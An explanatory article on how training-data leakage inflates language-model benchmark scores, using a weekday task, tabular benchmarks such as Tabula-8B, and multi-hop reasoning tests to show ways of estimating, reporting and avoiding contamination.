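An evaluator who finds a leak still has to estimate what the score would have been without it. The simplest way is to compare the model's accuracy on test items whose answers are in the training data with its accuracy on the rest.

### How much the leak added

Let c be coverage, the share of attested items. If the model gets a share r of those items right and a share s of the others, its score is:

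score = cr + (1 − c)s

If the model would have scored s on the whole test without the leak, the leak added:

inflation = score − s = c(r − s)

For example, suppose coverage is 90 percent, and the model answers 99 percent of the attested items correctly but only 40 percent of the rest. Its overall score is 93.1 percent, which is inflated by 53.1 points.

An experiment with invented people comes close to measuring r and s directly. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. They trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. After fine-tuning on questions about most of this group,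 the best version correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about the rest of the group, but 1 percent of those about people outside it. If a test drew half its questions from each group, the model would score 38.5 percent, and 37.5 points of that would be inflation.

The second group was also slightly harder because the model correctly answered only 82 percent of single-fact questions about these people, compared with 99 percent for the first group. That difference is much too small to explain a score of 1 percent.

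Nobody has published r and s for the weekday task, but Tabula-8B's score limits what they could be. If e is the share of answers that were wrong, then even if every error fell on an unattested date:

inflation ≤ e × c / (1 − c)

Tabula-8B got 0.6 percent of the workouts wrong. If T4 contained the weekdays for 90 percent of all the workouts, the inflation calculated from the formula would be at most 5.4 points. At 99 percent coverage the limit would be about 59 points, but only one workout in a hundred would be left for measuring s.

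### When the estimate misleads

The formula assumes that both groups of items would have been equally hard without the leak. Rare dates may be harder for other reasons, such as the way a tokeniser splits them. If the model in the first example could have answered 60 percent of the attested items without having seen the answers, the leak added 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.60), or 35.1 points, instead of 53.1. A control model can reveal this problem, because it should also do worse on the unattested items if they are harder.

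The estimated inflation can also be too low if the supposedly clean items have leaked from somewhere else. A date missing from T4 may still appear with its weekday in Llama's pretraining data. The model would then do well on both groups, and the estimate would be close to zero.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-scan benchmarks, subtracts a model's accuracy without duplicated images from its accuracy on the official test. The paper treats a difference near zero as the dangerous outcome, because people routinely take it as proof that the benchmark was sound. The audit therefore adds a third test on images from a separate collection, after removing any that occur in the training data.

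Training on leaked items can also raise the score on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are reworded duplicates of any given item in MBPP, the set of Python exercises. They then added duplicates of half of the MuSR puzzles to fine-tuning data at that rate. On the duplicated half, Olmo 3's accuracy ended up 16.9 points higher than in a clean run, and on the other half it ended up 11.4 points higher. Part of the 11.4-point gap arose because accuracy fell during the clean run.

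If the two halves were equally hard to begin with, the formula would give less than 3 points of inflation, but the average gain over the whole test was about 14 points. Memorised weekdays should improve scores on unattested dates less than this suggests, unless the leaked rows also teach the model a method that works for those dates.

High coverage leaves few items for estimating s. In a test of 200 items with 90 percent coverage, only 20 are unattested. If the model gets 8 of them right, the 95 percent Wilson interval for s is 22 to 61 percent. With r at 99 percent, the estimated inflation could be from 34 to 69 points.

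### How one dataset changes an average

A benchmark usually reports an average over many datasets, which dilutes the effect of any one leak. If n datasets have a mean lift of m, a dataset with a lift of x contributes x/n to the mean, and removing it lowers the mean by:

(x − m) / (n − 1)

The workouts have a lift of 78.2 points, which contributes about 0.5 points to Tabula-8B's mean of 14.6 over 165 datasets. Among the 55 datasets with several categories, they contribute 1.4 points to a mean of 10.9, and removing them would lower that mean to about 9.7. Removing them would change this group's median of −0.3 by only a fraction of a point, because the median depends on the middle of the ranking and the workouts are near the top.

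Gorla and Puduppully recalculated the averages for the 119 two-answer and categorical datasets after removing five that they list as contaminated. The table compares Tabula-8B's performance on these five with that of Alpaca, the control model, which had general instruction training but no training on tables.

| Dataset removed | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca's lift | Tabula-8B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
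| Pokémon types | 85.0 | 74.2 | 10.8 |
| Peloton workouts | 78.2 | 0.0 | 78.2 |
| Udemy courses | 67.9 | 62.6 | 5.3 |
| Women's labour force | 42.8 | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| A second Pokémon dataset | 6.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

Without those datasets, Tabula-8B's mean lift fell from 6.5 to 4.3 points. Alpaca had also done well on some of them, so its mean fell too, from 1.6 to 0.3, and Tabula-8B's lead shrank only from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

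Most of this small fall in the lead comes from removing the workouts, which alone would reduce the lead to about 4.3 points. But Alpaca probably did badly on the workouts because of the question format. Keeping the workouts and replacing Alpaca's score with Alpaca+Q's 94.2 percent would also reduce the lead to about 4.3 points. The fall is therefore weak evidence that T4's contents produced the lead.

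The five datasets may not be the only ones with leaks. Gorla and Puduppully used accuracy to choose which datasets to search for, and some with lower accuracy have a very high lift. Tabula-8B scored 93.9 percent on a dataset of Indian Premier League cricket matches, a lift of 80 points, and its lift on a dataset of Bangalore restaurants was 72.8 points. Both datasets remained in the recalculated average. An evaluator who can search for only ten datasets should probably choose the ten with the highest lift.

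Repeated datasets can affect a median more than a single leak does. Ten of the 64 two-answer datasets have a majority baseline of exactly 65.1 percent, and most of their names mention diabetes, so they are probably copies of one well-known table. Tabula-8B beat the baseline on all ten. Counting the table only once leaves 55 datasets, and the model failed to beat the baseline on 30 of them. The median lift is then zero or lower, instead of 2.5.

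### Price datasets and a leaky control

For the quartile tasks, Gorla and Puduppully compared Tabula-8B with Alpaca+Q on 26 datasets, after setting aside the 20 used to train Alpaca+Q. They divided the 26 by risk of contamination. On 12 datasets about shares and other financial matters, Tabula-8B led by 17.9 points. On the other 14, the two models performed about equally, with a mean lift of 6.5 points for Tabula-8B and 6.7 for Alpaca+Q.

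They attribute Tabula-8B's lead on the financial datasets to contamination. The comparison supports this, but the model may also have been better at inferring the answer from the other prices in the prompt, after training on millions of rows in the same format.

Alpaca+Q may also have benefited from a leak. It beat Tabula-8B by 17.5 points on a dataset of medical insurance prices, but four of its 20 training tables were also insurance datasets and may be copies of that one. Without the medical insurance dataset, Tabula-8B's lead across all the quartile tasks would grow from 8.2 to about 9.2 points. Evaluators therefore need to check a control model's training data as carefully as the tested model's.

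### Dropping the task or narrowing the claim

Correcting a score is often harder than changing the test or the claim. The table lists six repairs.

| Repair | Applied to the weekday task | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | Remove the workouts from the benchmark | The replacement needs its own audit |
| Narrow the claim | Claim only that the model knows the weekdays of recent dates | No evidence about reasoning |
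| Report two scores | Separate the dates attested in T4 from the rest | Needs the training data, and may leave few clean items |
| Choose rare keys | Use dates in 2049 | Rare keys may be harder for other reasons |
| Invent entities or rules | Give every month 30 days | The model may fail to learn the invention |
| Filter the items | Keep only dates that never occur with their weekday | Few or unusual items may remain |

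Dropping the workouts weakens a benchmark of tables very little, because they were never good evidence of reasoning over tables. Gorla and Puduppully go further. They recommend assuming that data from widely copied sources, such as share prices and Kaggle competitions, is contaminated unless there is evidence otherwise, and generally excluding it. Every dataset in UniPredict comes from Kaggle, though not necessarily from a competition, so an evaluator who applied this rule broadly could have to discard the whole benchmark.

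A replacement test can bring new problems, as OpenAI found with programming benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company gave up this popular set of real software problems because of flawed tests and contamination. It had audited 27.6 percent of the set, choosing problems that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 percent of those. The company encouraged others to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that one too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

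Narrowing the claim takes no computing time, and it may be enough for a developer who cares only about ordinary use. Spiesberger and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own work, that it hardly matters how far a model's skills extend beyond its training data if developers are content to train it on every common task. They accept this as a valid aim but want developers to acknowledge that they have abandoned the usual separation between training and test data. They also doubt that even very good coverage of familiar cases would be equivalent to being able to handle new ones.

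For the weekday task, a narrower claim should specify the period tested, such as "the model gives correct weekdays for dates from 2019 to 2022". Leaving the same score in an average labelled "tabular reasoning" would still present it as evidence of that ability.

### Reporting suspect and clean items separately

If the evaluator can search the training data, reporting r and s separately is better than reporting one corrected score, because readers can judge whether the two groups are comparable. The report should include the number of items in each group and, for attested items, how often the pairs occur.

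Anthropic has published a version of this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with closed training data. *SWE-bench*, a page in a third-party summary of the model's system card, describes the method. A Claude model compared each programming solution with the published one and estimated the probability that the solution was memorised. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and gave little weight to overlap that any competent solution would have. *Section 6*, another page of the summary, reports that Mythos Preview's results held up at every threshold for excluding suspect answers.

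This method would not work for weekdays. A long program can contain a memorised comment that reveals its source, but the correct answer for 30 November 2021 is "Tuesday" whether the model memorised it or calculated it. Any suspicion of memorisation has to be based on the key, which here is the date, for example on how often it appears with its weekday in open web text.

According to a related page of the summary, Anthropic chooses its method for each test based on whether it can build variants of the same difficulty. It left out the results for MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

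Cleaning the training data remains the more common practice, but published cleaning methods work poorly even against reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the decontamination method described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed 0.78 percent of the duplicates they had found of CodeForces problems and 0.04 percent of the MBPP duplicates. Combining all the methods they tried removed 10.87 and 0.57 percent, respectively. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data used to train Olmo 3. Olmo's developers had reported results on that benchmark and have since fixed the error.

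Arazi, Shapira and Reichart (2025) took more care over the datasets for TabSTAR, their model for tables. They selected 350 training datasets by hand and found many duplicates in the public collections Kaggle and OpenML. They also warn that earlier exposure to popular benchmarks may have compromised models such as Tabula-8B. Removing duplicate datasets prevents overlap and repeated counting, but not task leakage.

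### Rare keys and invented facts

Rare keys keep the test close to the original and require no fine-tuning, but rarity affects models differently. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on multi-hop questions about real facts without letting them write out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent of the two-hop questions right, and 52 percent when the questions used facts that Greenblatt considered more familiar. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent on the original questions and 53 percent on the familiar ones.

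These models had to know the facts before they could combine them, so Claude's lower score on the less familiar facts may not reflect weaker reasoning. A calendar test is less affected by this problem, because a model can calculate the weekday of a rare date without knowing anything about it.

A stricter method is to invent the entities, which guarantees that no earlier document contains the answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one of them was real. Success in this setting is strong evidence of reasoning, because memory alone can't supply the answer. Failure is much harder to interpret, since the same models can sometimes combine an invented fact with one from pretraining.

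Karmim and colleagues found that these failures can persist even when a model knows each fact separately. One model answered 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but almost none of the two-hop questions, and larger versions did no better. The largest had only 774 million parameters, so this is weak evidence of how current models would treat invented facts. It still shows that an evaluator should test each invented fact separately before concluding anything from a model's failure to combine them.

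The evaluator can avoid fine-tuning by putting the invented facts in the prompt, but this may change what the test measures. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed, and when the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Greenblatt points out that the task had become simple matching, since the model only had to find each value in a table. An invented calendar avoids this weakness only if the prompt gives the rule instead of listing every date.

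### Removing items that have a direct association

Another way to repair a test is to keep real facts but remove every item whose key and answer occur together in training text. This works best for multi-hop questions, because the model should know each fact but not have seen the first and last parts of the chain together.

A test might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But many pages about her also mention the United States, so a model could answer correctly by associating the two names, without knowing her birth year or anything about the Olympics.

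*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, finds that models frequently take such shortcuts. It describes knowledge-editing experiments in which researchers changed a fact inside a model, but some edits didn't affect multi-hop answers because certain neurons directly linked the first and last names in the chain of facts. The survey calls for tests that exclude these shortcuts.

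An evaluator with the training data can build such a test in five steps:

1. Write each question as a chain, with a key, one or more intermediate answers and a final answer.
2. Search the training data for documents that contain both the key and the final answer, under any of their common names.
3. Remove every question with a match.
4. Remove questions that a model could answer by guessing a common value, such as a large country.
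5. Ask about each fact separately, and score the full question only if the model knows all of them.

The second step should search whole documents, even though a search for leaked weekdays works better row by row. Accidental matches inflate an estimate of coverage, but when building a clean test, each one removes at most one harmless question, whereas keeping a leaked question could spoil the result. The search would rightly exclude the Olympics question because of pages about films, since a model could learn the association from them.

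Well-known people and places tend to appear with almost everything, so the filter leaves questions about less familiar facts. A model may fail these for lack of knowledge, which makes the fifth step important. The filter also depends on which text is searched. A model trained on other data may have seen the pair, and a closed model's developer may have used text that outside evaluators cannot check.

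The filter leaves only dates that nobody has written down with their weekday when it is applied to the plain weekday question, so it is a strict way of choosing rare keys. It is more useful when the question has an added step. For example, an evaluator could ask which weekday comes 79 days after 30 November 2021, and replace "79" with "the atomic number of gold". A model can recall that the date was a Tuesday and that gold is element 79, but it still has to do some arithmetic. It could work out that 79 days are eleven weeks and two days, which gives Thursday, or it could work out the new date and recall its weekday. The question therefore tests date arithmetic more directly than weekday calculation.

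### Building clean questions for closed models

Greenblatt's questions rely on a similar idea but need no search. They connect facts that people have little reason to mention together, such as the atomic number of technetium and the winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus that number. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which is used so often for Andrew Johnson that identifying him hardly counts as a step.

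On these questions, GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of the two-hop items right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. The Gemini evaluation relied on an indirect method of suppressing written reasoning, and Greenblatt acknowledges a small chance that some hidden reasoning raised the model's score. The code for the experiments on adding facts together is public, but Greenblatt removed the finished datasets and asked people not to post them, to keep them out of training data.

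Newer models can combine more facts. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every prompt, and the provider's records showed no reasoning tokens. Because the questions were new, Subramani stopped suspecting that the model had trained on them.

One set of these questions shows how to locate the difficult step. The full question starts from Albert Einstein's birthplace and leads through a river, a capital city and its airport to a chemical element. Astra answered it correctly 20 percent of the time. Naming the birthplace raised this to 62 percent, naming the river to 70 percent, and naming the capital to 100 percent. However, the final step depends on the number of letters in a surname, so only a few elements are plausible answers, and Greenblatt's limit on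 guessing would probably exclude the question.

Annotating every step gives similar information for a whole benchmark. *Omanic* (2026) introduces 967 four-hop questions, each divided into four single-hop questions with their answers, so that evaluators can see where a model goes wrong. People spent more than 300 hours on the annotations, or roughly 19 minutes per question. The annotations can reveal a direct association between the first and last facts, though they do not prevent one. If a model often answers the full question correctly while failing one of its parts, it has probably found a shortcut or guessed.

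### What to ask for when the training data is closed

Outsiders cannot calculate coverage for a closed model, but they can ask its developer for results on a second benchmark from the same field, which Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting beside each main one. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the second, the gain may depend on material specific to the main one. A lack of improvement on the second means little unless the model scores well above chance on it. The benchmark that Spiesberger and colleagues paired with MuSR had this problem, since Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on it and random guessing would have given about 24.

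They also recommend refreshing tests regularly or drawing questions at random from a growing pool. This makes copies less likely, but it prevents task leakage only if the answers are new too or the keys are rare.

For tables, Silvestri and colleagues offer a stricter comparison than random guessing. Two of their baselines estimate how likely each option is from the statistics of the table's columns. One always picks the most likely option, and the other chooses at random in proportion to the estimates. Beating both is better evidence of knowledge of the table than beating random guessing alone. For the workouts, the equivalent baseline would use how often the rider exercised on each day of the week, and any model that can match dates to weekdays would beat it easily. The comparison can therefore establish that a model has some knowledge, but not whether it remembered or calculated the answer.

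Gorla and Puduppully want reviewers to expect baselines, separate results for each type of task and an analysis of contamination as standard. If a language model for tables does not clearly outperform one with only general instruction training, they would require further evidence for any claim that it reasons over tables. Alpaca's result on the workouts adds the condition that the control must be able to handle the question format.

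### Checklist for a reviewer

1. Which ability does the paper claim to measure, and can a model answer the questions without it?
2. Does one field determine the answer, and does accuracy stay the same when the prompt contains only that field?
3. Did the authors search for keys together with their answers, or only for copies of test items?
4. How much of the training data did they search, and did it include the base model's pretraining data?
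5. What is the coverage for the whole test or a random sample of it?
6. How accurate is the model on attested and unattested items, and how many items are in each group?
7. Does a control model without the suspect data do worse, and can it handle the question format?
8. If the training data is closed, what happens with rare keys of equal difficulty?
9. How do the average and the lead over other models change without the suspect datasets and repeated copies?
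10. Does the paper's conclusion claim more than the clean items support?
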